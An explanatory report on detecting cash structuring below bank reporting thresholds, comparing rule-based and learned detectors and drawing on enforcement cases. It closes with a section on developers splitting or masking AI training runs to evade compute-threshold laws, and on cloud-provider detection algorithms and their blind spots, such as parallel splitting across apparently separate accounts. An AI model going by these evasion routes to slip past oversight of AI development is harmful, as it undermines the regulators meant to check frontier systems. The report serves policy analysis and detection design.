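Oracle lets each bank decide which customers form a household. A bank could use shared addresses, telephone numbers or joint accounts, but looser matching creates false links. For example, matching street addresses without apartment numbers would combine the deposits of everyone in a building. Banks also write many rules that check payments between two parties at a time, according to Deprez and colleagues. Such a rule may check one person's payments to two others without adding them together.

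This limitation is worse when customers use several banks. If the boat seller had used three, none of them could have seen enough deposits to reach the minimum count. Kern's patent allows for combining data from several institutions, but Tariq, Kaja and Hassani say in *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling* (2026) that the technology for sharing such data without exposing customers' private information is too immature for large-scale use.

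FinCEN receives reports from all the banks, but it can't fill this gap because banks don't report a $9,000 deposit unless they find it suspicious.

Cash is harder to follow between banks than electronic money. In a wire transfer between banks, both have a record that identifies the other party, but a bank that takes in banknotes knows who deposited them and has no record of who held them before.

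### Using timing and links

Learned detectors use a statistical model instead of a handful of fixed limits. Developers train the model on many measurements of each customer and on past cases that investigators have confirmed or cleared. It learns which combinations of measurements tend to occur in confirmed cases. A $9,000 deposit might then raise little suspicion in a restaurant's account but a lot in an office worker's.

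Many of these measurements concern timing. At OCBC, a bank in Singapore, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, calculated customers' activity over 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and compared the latest week with the 180-day record. A simple version of this comparison divides the last seven days' cash deposits by the weekly average over the 180 days. The restaurant's ratio is about 1. The boat seller made no cash deposits earlier in the 180 days, so the ratio is 180 ÷ 7, or about 26, the highest possible.

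The order of payments matters too. Tariq and Hassani (2026), in *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation*, trace money from account to account for up to five steps. In the version that uses dates, they connect a payment into an account only with payments out of it made at the same time or later, and carry forward the smaller amount. If someone receives $9,000 on Wednesday and sends $8,800 to another account on Thursday, the method counts $8,800 as having passed through, but it wouldn't count the $8,800 if it had left on Tuesday.

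Other methods concentrate on the pattern of links. Deprez and colleagues developed a score for a form of smurfing in which one account pays several intermediaries, who all pay the same final account. When there is only one final account, the score is

(share of intermediaries linked to the final account) − (share of pairs of intermediaries linked to each other)

Suppose account A pays B, C and D, and all three pay E but not each other. The score for A is 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum. If B and C also pay each other, one of the three possible pairs is linked, and the score falls to about 0.67. Such links lower the score because friends or colleagues often pay one another, while people recruited only to pass money along have less reason to.

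This basic score doesn't take account of amounts or dates, so a $10 payment counts as much as a $9,000 one. It also works better for transfers than for cash. If A hands banknotes to B, C and D, the bank has no record of it and sees only the payments into E. E then looks much like any account that receives money from three people, such as a landlord's.

### Tests on invented crimes

Researchers can rarely use real bank records, so they often test detectors on artificial ones. In *AMLNet*, Huda, Foo and colleagues (2025) built both the artificial records and a detector. Their simulation of Australian banking produced 1,090,173 transactions, of which they labelled 1,745 as money laundering.

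The researchers wrote the splitting patterns themselves. The simplest pattern splits a sum into several nearly equal parts, each below $9,500. The most elaborate splits it into four to nine parts, with one or two between $8,500 and $9,900, and spreads them over a few days. The researchers then chose the detector's measurements, which include sequences of transactions just below the reporting threshold, so the detector had a measurement designed to pick up the pattern they had put into the data.

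The detector performed well, as expected. Its precision, the share of flagged transactions that carried the laundering label, was 0.84. Its recall, the share of laundering transactions it flagged, was 0.97. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.90.

Huda and colleagues did not give separate results for structuring. About 321 of the labelled transactions involved structuring or similar ways of introducing money. A recall of 0.97 across the whole dataset would mean the detector missed about 52 transactions, so even if all of those were among the 321, it found more than 80 percent of that group. But this is very weak evidence of how the detector would perform on real customers, who may split cash in ways the simulation did not include.

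The researchers tried to avoid giving the detector an unfair advantage by training it only after the data was complete and keeping the generator's logic from it. The circularity remains, because the same people chose both the patterns and the clues. They also reviewed patterns the detector had missed and adjusted the simulation until detection rates and other measures met their targets.

When they retrained and tested the detector on SynthAML, an artificial dataset from another group, its F1 score fell to 0.69. Because the detector had learned from SynthAML's own labels, even this did not test whether a detector trained on one set of crimes could recognise another. In further tests on their own data, leaving out the timing measurements reduced precision from 0.84 to 0.74, and leaving out the link measurements instead reduced it to 0.77. Recall hardly changed, so timing and links helped mainly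 by preventing false alerts, at least in the simulated bank.

Deprez and colleagues recognised that adding patterns to artificial data could bias a test, so they used two kinds of data. The first was a set of 66 artificial networks to which they had added smurfing patterns. When they combined their score with a decision tree (a learned series of if-else questions), an average of 98 percent of the ten highest-ranked accounts belonged to a pattern. This was partly because the patterns were so common. In the smallest networks, 40 to 74 percent of all accounts belonged to one.

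The second kind came from an IBM simulator, for which other researchers had designed the simulated crimes. The table shows how many of each method's 1,000 highest-ranked accounts were involved in the same form of smurfing. It counts only accounts with more than a tenth of their transactions in the pattern.

| | Smaller IBM dataset | Larger IBM dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 515,080 | 2,054,390 |
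| Accounts in the smurfing pattern | About 185 | About 300 |
| Found by the score alone | 1 | 0 |
| Found by the best version with decision trees | 122 | 5 |
| Found by a neural network that also used amounts | 153 | 190 |

The score alone was nearly useless on both datasets. The decision trees did well on the smaller dataset but failed on the larger one, where the pattern was rarer. The neural network did much better there, probably because it was also given the amounts and number of transactions. Deprez and colleagues point out that investigators cannot easily see why a neural network has flagged someone, which is a drawback for a bank that must explain its suspicions in a SAR.

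A model with high precision can also miss much of the laundering. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), a model tested on artificial data raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct, a precision of 0.89. But the area under its precision-recall curve, which measures performance over all possible alert thresholds and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.0469. Because precision was so high among the top 72, an area this small means that the 64 correct alerts covered a tiny part of the laundering in the data, probably no more than about 6 percent. Adding a second model cut the alerts to 65 and the correct ones to 59. The paper cautions that its numbers do not carry over to real payment systems.

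### Tests at real banks

Tariq and colleagues used real records of 385,100 accounts from Libra Internet Bank, 600 of which the bank's alerts had flagged. Without using labels, their model grouped accounts that exchanged a lot of money and ranked them by how unusual their activity was. The top 1 percent (3,851 accounts) included about 79 percent of the flagged accounts.

The same 1 percent also included about 95 percent of the accounts the bank later reported. The detection rates for these accounts are all multiples of 1/22, so there were apparently only 22 of them, and the model ranked 21 in the top 1 percent. This is a good result, but with so few accounts, one or two more misses would have changed it noticeably.

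The test measures agreement with the bank's earlier decisions. If the bank had overlooked a customer who was splitting cash, the test would count an alert about that customer as a false alarm. Tariq and colleagues also claim that one analyst could do the work of six with their system, because each alert would involve fewer accounts. This assumes that an analyst spends one minute on each account, but the researchers didn't time any analysts.

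They intend their model mainly to sort alerts that a bank's rules have already produced. Tariq and Hassani likewise present their system as an addition to existing ones, with people still checking the alerts. A model used this way could save analysts from reviewing the restaurant every month, but it could not find the boat seller if the rules had added up deposits by customer and raised no alert.

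The best evidence from everyday use comes from OCBC, where Zhang and colleagues ran their model for a month. The bank's old rules had produced 211 alerts a month, of which analysts confirmed 61 percent. The new model produced more alerts, 302, and analysts confirmed a larger share of them, 89 percent. Confirmed cases rose from about 129 a month to about 269.

The researchers work for the bank, and the trial was short. They did not randomly assign customers to the old or new system, so some of the increase could reflect a change in the cases themselves. Analysts also read a computer-written explanation of each alert before deciding whether to confirm it, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the decisions.

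The OCBC model was also built to detect a different crime. It flags money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and quickly pass it on, and OCBC trained it partly on accounts that the police had ordered the bank to freeze. Its most influential measurements were the customer's age, how many accounts they had, and how recently they had opened one. None of these would help much in deciding whether someone had split a cash deposit.

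## How often the alerts and reports are right

A monitoring rule can flag a customer who is not splitting cash deposits, or miss one who is. Banks see false alerts every day, because analysts close the alerts that have an innocent explanation. They learn about misses only if someone examines activity that raised no alert. There is therefore much less evidence on misses, and a good deal of it comes from banks that regulators later punished.

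### Why a good rule can still be wrong most of the time

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers who use cash, and 0.1 percent of them are structuring. Its rule flags 90 percent of the customers who are structuring and 1 percent of everyone else. These numbers are invented.

| | Structuring | Not structuring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
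| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alerts, or about 8 percent, are right. The rule wrongly flags just one honest customer in a hundred, but there are 999 honest customers for every one who is structuring.

The general formula is

share of alerts that are right = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of customers who are structuring, s is the share of those the rule catches, and f is the share of other customers it flags. Catching every structurer instead of 90 percent would raise the result only to 9 percent. Cutting f from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to 47 percent.

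How often an alert is right depends as much on the customers as on the rule. If 1 percent of customers were structuring, the original rule would be right 48 percent of the time. The same software could therefore look poor at one bank and good at another. Nobody knows this share for a real bank, so the formula cannot replace counting the outcomes of actual alerts.

### From alerts to suspicious activity reports

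The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* gives 2017 figures from nineteen banks, each with at least about $50 billion in assets. Together, the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or about four for every hundred alerts.

The institute represents large banks and ran the survey to support changes to rules it considers outdated. The surveyed banks employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this kind of compliance, so they have an interest in showing that much of the work is wasted.

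Even if the counts are accurate, 4 percent is not the share of alerts that were right. Several alerts about one customer can end in a single SAR, which lowers the ratio, and some SARs start with a teller instead of an alert, which raises it. Analysts may also mistakenly close an alert on someone who was structuring but gave a convincing explanation, or report someone who was not structuring.

The figure covers alerts of every kind. At the banks that sorted their alerts by type, 18 percent of the alerts concerned structuring, and those may be right more or less often than the average alert. The ratio depends on how many alerts a bank chooses to raise. OCBC's old rules, for example, raised few alerts about money mules, and analysts confirmed most of them.

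### From reports to investigations

The banks also counted how often law enforcement followed up with questions. Among those that kept records, the median was 4 percent of SARs. For currency transaction reports (CTRs), the average was 0.44 percent.

Follow-up questions understate how often investigators use SARs, because investigators can read a report in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The two 4 percent figures also describe different groups of banks, and one is a median while the other is a ratio of totals. Multiplying them, which gives one alert in 625, is therefore not a reliable way to estimate how many alerts are useful.

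The Bank Policy Institute reports that 3,545 structuring SARs led to follow-up. If a quarter of the 640,000 SARs cited structuring, as in recent national figures, about 2 percent of those would have led to follow-up. The true share would be higher if only some of the banks supplied follow-up counts.

The Government Accountability Office, which neither files Bank Secrecy Act reports nor investigates crimes with them, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). More than 72 percent said they had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Those who used the reports most often found them helpful for identifying new suspects.

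GAO's later study of CTRs found that in 2023 law enforcement agencies opened fewer than 3 percent of the CTRs from the previous ten years, even counting searches in the agencies' own systems. This is consistent with the 72 percent figure, which is a share of investigators, because an investigator who searches the database in every case will still open only a tiny part of it.

Neither figure measures accuracy. A CTR that nobody reads is not a false alarm, and a SAR that nobody reads may be completely correct.

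### What U.S. Bank found below its limits

Some of the best evidence on misses comes from U.S. Bank, which tested activity below its own alert limits and then stopped. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank set its software to produce a certain number of alerts each month, and capped the six rules that generated the most. It had 22 such rules in all. Three sets of reviews give some idea of what it missed:

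| Review | What reviewers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own tests, in the year to November 2011 | Samples from immediately below the alert limits | On average, 50 percent led to a SAR |
| An outside consultant, in about 2014 | 68 accounts that rules had picked out in 2013 but that fell below the limits | 26 accounts, or 38 percent, were "productive or potentially productive" |
| Later reviews of old transactions | Several six-month periods between 2012 and 2016 | More than 24,000 alerts and 2,121 late SARs |

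Half of the sampled activity deserved a SAR, which was strong evidence that the limits were too high. Some employees wanted to lower the limits, but the bank ended the tests in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that the bank did so because the tests were exposing a problem it had not fixed.

The consultant's result is less precise. If the 68 accounts were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 27 to 50 percent. The label "productive or potentially productive" also meant only that the consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the activity.

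The later reviews produced about nine suspicious activity reports (SARs) for every hundred alerts, far fewer than the bank's own tests had. The reviews covered a much wider range of activity, including money transfers by non-customers, while the tests had looked just below the limits, where suspicious activity is more likely. Of the 2,121 late SARs, 1,528 were late because the bank had suppressed alerts.

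Another setting stopped the rules from producing a new alert on an account that had triggered one in the past 90 days, even if the first had led to a SAR. This could have hidden people who split cash repeatedly. A customer who deposited $9,000 several times a week might have triggered one alert and then gone unnoticed for three months. In 2013, a review of three rules found that this setting had suppressed about 6,900 alerts worth pursuing.

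The caps limited the work to what a small staff could handle. In 2012 the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators. FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million and later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. The bank's parent company also admitted to prosecutors that it had willfully failed to maintain an effective program and to report suspicious activity, so the evidence doesn't come only from FinCEN, which was arguing for a penalty.

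The 50 percent figure for U.S. Bank is a share of the activity reviewed, not of all the activity the bank should have reported, and FinCEN does not say which of the capped rules concerned structuring. The figure therefore does not show that the bank missed half of all structuring. The rule in the invented example caught 900 of 1,000 structurers. If the 100 it missed were among 200 customers just below its limit, a test of those 200 would also find 50 percent suspicious, even though the rule had missed only 10 percent of structurers.

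### TD Bank and cash that nobody split

TD Bank switched off some of the rules that might have caught suspicious cash. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), which imposed a $1.3 billion penalty, managers in 2011 "paused" a rule for large cash deposits into business accounts and left it off for at least a decade. In 2013 the bank also switched off two rules for funnel accounts, which receive cash in one region, often in amounts below the reporting threshold, and soon pay it out in another.

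When TD Bank adjusted its remaining rules, it concentrated on reducing false alarms. A 2017 review recommended that it also pay attention to finding real cases. A bank that judges its rules only by the share of alerts that become suspicious activity reports (SARs) can improve its score by raising fewer alerts, and the score does not count the customers it then misses.

In the best-known case at TD Bank, a network run by Da Ying Sze moved more than $400 million through the bank, mostly in cash. The scheme did not depend on keeping deposits below $10,000. A federal prosecutor quoted by the Department of Justice said that one network had "dumped piles of cash on the bank's counters". The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* also describes large cash deposits into accounts held in other people's names.

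The bank filed CTRs on this cash, but Sze kept his name off many of them. More than 500, covering over $400 million, did not properly identify him. They averaged about $800,000 each, so a search for deposits just below $10,000 would have been little use. Sze gave bank employees gift cards, and at least once an employee accepted a photo of someone else's identification on his phone. Causing a bank to file an incomplete report is also illegal, but it differs from splitting deposits. According to FinCEN, Sze pleaded guilty to taking part in a money laundering conspiracy, running an unlicensed money business and bribing bank employees.

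In May 2020, branch employees told the bank's investigators that two members of the network were working together at several branches and cash machines. The SAR that followed did not name both of them as subjects. A manager later told the branch to stop sending such warnings for six months because an investigation was already under way.

Structuring is more likely to have played a part in the funnel accounts, but it is hard to say how much. The five accounts FinCEN describes in detail received about $12 million by wire, and people then withdrew a similar amount from cash machines in Colombia. The rules TD Bank switched off could have found split deposits, but FinCEN does not estimate how many they would have found.

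### When structuring is the only offence

A report can correctly identify structuring without uncovering any other crime. Richard Weber, then head of criminal investigations at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), told Reuters in 2015, in a story carried by the Lincoln Daily News, that structuring was sometimes the only sign of other crimes. Two years later, an official review of his division's cases found that other crimes were uncommon.

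In *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), an independent watchdog over the IRS, examined a random sample of 301 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. In all of them, the government had taken money through a civil process, mainly for structuring.

The auditors could determine the source of the money in 278 cases. In 252, or 91 percent, they found no evidence that the money came from crime or was involved in any illegal activity besides structuring, though IRS investigators had established tax violations in 21 of them. The other 26 cases did involve illegal money or activity, so structuring accompanied some other offence in 47 cases, or 17 percent of the 278.

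The 91 percent figure depends on what investigators looked for and wrote down. If the money in all 23 unclear cases was illegal, the share of cases with lawful money would fall to 84 percent. The IRS objected to distinguishing between lawful and illegal money, since structuring is illegal whatever the source of the money.

These cases do not represent everyone who structures deposits. Some prosecutors' offices had encouraged quick seizures followed by a settlement, which would favour simple cases against businesses with money in the bank. Cases against drug dealers charged mainly with trafficking or money laundering would not have been in the sample. TIGTA's result is good evidence about the cases the IRS chose to pursue in this way, but not that 91 percent of all structured cash is legal.

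### What the account holders told investigators

TIGTA's files also help with the narrower question of whether investigators were right about structuring itself. The auditors read seizure warrant applications or similar documents for 235 investigations. Many listed the patterns that banks' rules look for:

- 89 percent listed cash transactions between $9,000 and $10,000.
- 86 percent listed transactions on consecutive days.
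- 64 percent listed several transactions on the same day.
- 37 percent included same-day transactions that the bank had added up and reported on a CTR anyway.
- 29 percent included some transactions above $10,000.

Investigators chose these customers partly for such patterns, so the first figure is not evidence of bunching among cash deposits generally. The transactions above $10,000 are harder to explain if the customer always wanted to avoid a report.

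Investigators interviewed many of the owners, mostly after the seizure. TIGTA had records of 229 interviews:

| What the owner said | Interviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that cash above $10,000 required some kind of form | 166 | 72% |
| Deliberately kept transactions below $10,000 | 166 | 72% |
| Both of these | 141 | 62% |
| Gave a reasonable explanation, such as buying stock or a limit in an insurance policy | 54 | 24% |
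| Wanted to keep the transactions from the government | 39 | 17% |

The share who admitted both points, 62 percent, is the closest figure here to a measured success rate for detecting structuring. It is probably higher than the rate for SARs in general, because investigators had already selected these cases and obtained a warrant in most of them. Even so, 59 owners said they did not know about the form, and if that was true, they could not have meant to evade it.

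The interviews are imperfect evidence in both directions. Owners had a reason to deny knowing about the form. But agents advised only five of the 229 of their right to remain silent, and many owners did not yet know that the government had taken their money, so some may have agreed that they stayed below $10,000 without explaining why.

In 43 of the 54 cases where the owner gave a reasonable explanation, TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered it. Another 30 owners gave reasons such as bank fees, safety, a friend's advice or the trouble of filling out forms. Some of these would be poor defences, since a person who keeps deposits small to save time on forms is still trying to avoid the report.

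### How prosecutors proved intent

Two cases show what can persuade a court when nobody alleges that the money came from crime. FinCEN's *Judge Rules Defendant Guilty of Structuring; No Connection to Criminal Activity Alleged* describes a limousine business owner who deposited about $140,000 into two accounts over five months in 2007. All but two of his approximately fifteen deposits were between $9,000 and $9,900.

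On one visit, one defendant handed a teller two stacks of $10,000 for his personal and business accounts. When the teller began to prepare a currency transaction report, he took $100 from each stack. The judge convicted him over that transaction but acquitted him on a second structuring charge. His assistant had told investigators that he often gave her cash to deposit, although the business did not normally take in that kind of money.

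The other defendant made deposits of between $5,000 and nearly $10,000 at various branches over several weeks. In FinCEN's *Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring, No Illicit Origin of Funds Alleged* (2010), the defendant held back some cash at one branch so that the bank would not file a CTR, then deposited it at another, all in less than an hour. The jury convicted him for that day's transactions but not on the charge that covered several days.

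Both convictions depended on evidence that the defendant changed what he was doing because of the report. A long run of deposits below $10,000 was enough to raise suspicion, and similar patterns were often enough to get a seizure warrant, but the jury in the second case evidently wanted more proof before convicting.

A change partway through a series of transactions can also be useful evidence. The Department of Justice charged Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, over cash he withdrew to pay another person. It alleged that he withdrew about $1.7 million between 2010 and 2014 and began keeping the withdrawals below $10,000 in about July 2012. Someone who saw only the later withdrawals would not see the change.

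### Why prosecutions are not an error rate

The Justice Department prosecuted 787 structuring cases with 1,126 defendants between 2009 and 2014, according to figures its spokesman gave Reuters. Banks filed more than 500,000 reports of structuring between March 2012 and March 2015. The Lincoln Daily News carried both figures. That is about 131 cases and at least 167,000 reports a year, or roughly one case for every 1,270 reports.

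This does not mean that 1,269 of those reports were wrong. The periods only partly overlap, a bank may file several reports on one customer, and one case may have several defendants. Convicting a customer also takes much stronger evidence than filing a suspicious activity report (SAR).

The count also leaves out other ways prosecutors may use a correct report. They can charge the customer with drug trafficking or tax fraud instead, or settle for money. TIGTA found 37 investigations in which the government appeared to have agreed not to prosecute as part of a civil settlement. Some reports help an investigation already under way.

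The ratio also depends on how many cases the government wants to bring. After the IRS decided in October 2014 to stop most seizures of lawfully earned money for structuring alone, investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015. The accuracy of banks' reports could hardly have changed that much in a year. Even if every SAR were correct, the ratio would still be tiny if prosecutors had time for only 131 cases a year.

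### Splitting that nobody detected

All of these figures leave out people whom no bank, investigator or researcher noticed. Below-threshold tests find some missed cases, but only among transactions that came close to triggering a rule. A customer who deposits $4,000 at each of five banks may not come close at any of them. Reviews of old transactions have the same limitation if they only apply a more sensitive version of the old rules.

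If banks released the amounts of their cash deposits, a bunching estimate could reveal this splitting, but only in deposits close to $10,000.

Banks could instead review a random sample of customers who triggered no alert, but the sample would have to be very large. In the invented example, 100 structurers remain among the 989,110 customers whom the rule did not flag, or about one in 9,900. A random sample of 10,000 of these customers would contain one structurer on average, with a 36 percent chance of containing none. The analyst would also have to recognise any structurer in the sample from one bank's records alone.

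## Proposals for detecting training runs split below a compute threshold

Researchers call it compute structuring when a developer splits or disguises an AI training run to stay below the number of operations at which a law applies, much as the boat seller split $27,000 in cash. Nobody appears to have published a confirmed case, so the work on detection consists of proposals, simulations and arguments.

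### Training compute and the laws that count it

Developers train a model by running large amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of additions, multiplications and similar operations that this takes. For most language models, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* The formula therefore implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

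An auditor can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran and the share of their capacity they used. The two estimates can differ by a factor of two even when nobody cheats, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

| Law | Threshold in operations | Status in December 2026 |
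|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Ended in January 2025 |

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold could pose "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The provider must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California requires developers above its threshold to publish safety information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million.

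The Commission has been able to enforce the EU rules since August 2, 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

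The EU threshold may not stay at 10²⁵. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Euronews (2025) reported that the CCIA, an industry group, had already complained that the EU's planned amendments did not raise the threshold. Those amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, and did not roll back anything already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes.

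In addition to reporting by developers, the American executive order of 2023 called for cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to identify foreign customers who were training highly capable models. The Department of Commerce proposed a customer-identification rule in 2024 but does not appear to have finalized it. American cloud providers therefore seem to have no general duty to verify who is training a large model on their chips.

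The EU AI Act counts the "cumulative amount of computation used for training" a model, so splitting a run does not reduce the legal total. A developer who split an above-threshold run and did not report it would be breaking the law, but this could be hard to detect because an outsider might see only the separate pieces.

### Five assumptions about cloud providers

The most detailed proposal for finding the pieces comes from Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They would have cloud providers do most of the monitoring, an idea they take from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Their argument rests on five assumptions:

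1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can run the training of a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced models of its time.
2. Providers can record the important measurements of each workload (a job that a customer runs on rented chips) without looking at the customer's code or data. These include the hardware, the running time, the network traffic and the energy used.
3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
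4. Providers can share information about large workloads with each other or with a central regulator, using customer identifiers instead of names if necessary.
5. Developers want to finish training in a reasonable time. Seferis and Fist put the practical maximum at about 18 months and the typical length at about 100 days.

Seferis and Fist's fifth assumption sets out their goal, which is to force an evader to take three years or more. They do not expect to make evasion impossible, but they think a delay that long would be enough, because by then other developers would have moved well ahead and regulators would have had time to respond.

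The second assumption is the safest, at least for the simplest measurements, because providers already measure how much computing each customer uses to bill them, as Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*. The fourth assumption is the furthest from being true. Seferis and Fist say providers only partly share such information today, and that the main obstacle is political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate.

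The first assumption also has a problem. Perhaps fewer than ten companies can host an entire frontier run, but hosting one piece takes much less hardware, so a system that covered only the largest providers could miss pieces that ran elsewhere.

### Three kinds of compute structuring

Seferis and Fist sort compute structuring into three kinds. In the sequential kind, a developer trains a model in stages, each below the threshold, and starts each stage with the partly trained model from the previous one. They consider this kind the easiest because the training hardly changes.

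The second kind, which they call disaggregated, splits the work among several accounts or providers at the same time. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine what their copies have learned. Large training runs already work this way inside a single data centre, where very fast connections link the chips.

The third kind is masking, which makes training look like something else, such as a weather simulation or a service that answers users' questions. Masking does not involve splitting, but a provider that fails to recognise training will not count it towards any compute total.

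### Sorting the workloads

Seferis and Fist's first algorithm decides which workloads deserve attention. It compares each one with three limits: C for total operations, R for speed in operations per second, and B for the bandwidth between servers, which is how quickly they can pass data to each other. The steps are:

1. If the customer says that the workload is training, classify it as training.
2. If it reaches all three limits, classify it as training whatever the customer says.
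3. If it reaches one or two of them, classify it as potentially training.
4. If it reaches none, classify it as non-training.

For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting C at 10²⁴. C has to be much lower than the legal threshold because it is meant to detect parts of a run. They think R and B do not need the same reduction, because the speed and bandwidth of separate workloads do not add up over time as operations do.

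Customers could mask training as another kind of workload, so the algorithm does not rely on a fixed list of what training looks like. Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can add fake activity to a workload but cannot remove the operations that training needs. A disguised run of 10²⁵ operations still uses at least that many, so it exceeds C.

That argument is convincing for total operations but less so for bandwidth, because newer training methods need far less communication between some of the chips. The algorithm would still classify a workload that used these methods as potentially training if it exceeded either of the other two limits.

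### Adding the workloads together

The second algorithm takes one customer at a time and does the adding. For every period between the start of the customer's first workload and the end of the last, it collects the workloads that the first algorithm flagged and makes three checks:

1. It adds up workloads that ran one after another.
2. It adds up workloads that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, D.
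3. It adds up combinations of the two.

For each sum, the customer needs an inspection if

total operations ≥ C or total operations ÷ total time ≥ R

Here C is the legal threshold, 10²⁶ in this case. The data limit D would be the size of a frontier model multiplied by the expected number of updates during training, then reduced by a few orders of magnitude for safety. Meeting either condition leads only to an inspection, so it is more like a bank's alert than a finding that the customer broke the law.

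Seferis and Fist want R low enough that nobody could train a frontier model below it in less than three or four years. For 10²⁶ operations and three years, that gives

R = 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 365 × 24 × 60 × 60) ≈ 1.06 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

Suppose a developer splits a training run of 10²⁶ operations into twenty parts of 5 × 10²⁴, and the whole project takes 300 days. The parts could run one after another, for 15 days each, or all at once, for 300 days each.

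| | Total operations | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| One part, if they run in sequence | 5 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| One part, if they run at once | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| All twenty, in either case | 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ |

Each part is 5 percent of the legal threshold, but it is above 10²⁴, so the first algorithm flags it as possible training. The second algorithm adds up all twenty parts and gets 10²⁶, which is enough for an inspection.

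In the sequential case, the provider would not have to wait for the twentieth part, because the first already runs at more than three times the speed limit. Any unbroken sequence that reaches 10²⁶ operations within three years must include at least one part above the limit, so the speed test catches it even if the provider never connects the parts. Seferis and Fist's claim that their method works against sequential splitting is therefore well supported, as long as the limit is that low.

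In the parallel case, detection depends on adding the parts together. Each part runs at about 18 percent of the speed limit, and none comes near 10²⁶ operations. The algorithm will combine them only if it can identify them as belonging to one customer and exchanging data. If the twenty accounts appear to belong to twenty customers, each looks acceptable, as the boat seller's deposits did when the bank's rule totaled them by customer instead of by household.

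### How many customers would exceed the speed limit

A limit of 10¹⁸ operations a second is low by the standards of 2026. Rahman gives the speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip that many data centres use, as about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. The newer GB200 system contains 72 chips in one rack, each with a speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵. Dividing the limits by these speeds gives:

| Legal threshold | Speed limit for three years | H100 chips | Chips in GB200 racks |
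|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ (California, New York) | 1.06 × 10¹⁸ | About 1,070 | About 470 |
| 10²⁵ (EU) | 1.06 × 10¹⁷ | About 107 | About 47 |

Seven GB200 racks would exceed the speed limit for a threshold of 10²⁶, and a single rack would exceed the limit for the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues describe large training runs as using tens of thousands of chips, so under this method inspectors would visit customers with a small fraction of a leading developer's hardware.

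Nobody seems to have published the number of customers who rent this much. Dean Ball, a policy writer, says in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that most universities had at most a few hundred chips in 2024. That would usually put them below the higher limit. Some commercial customers are far above it. The Chinese company Tencent arranged to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If those chips are as fast as the ones in a GB200 rack, they total about 32 times the limit.

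A company could also need several hundred chips to answer its users' questions, run simulations or train smaller models that no law covers. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms, partly because they think few companies can afford frontier training. But the speed limit is far below frontier scale, so the number of companies that can afford frontier training is a poor guide to the number of inspections.

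Providers could reduce the false alarms somewhat by raising the limit. The first algorithm counts operations as if chips always ran at their theoretical full speed. If real training runs at 40 percent of that speed, a customer at the limit would need about seven and a half years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The provider could raise the limit to about 2,700 H100s, or 1,170 of the newer chips, and the run would still take three years.

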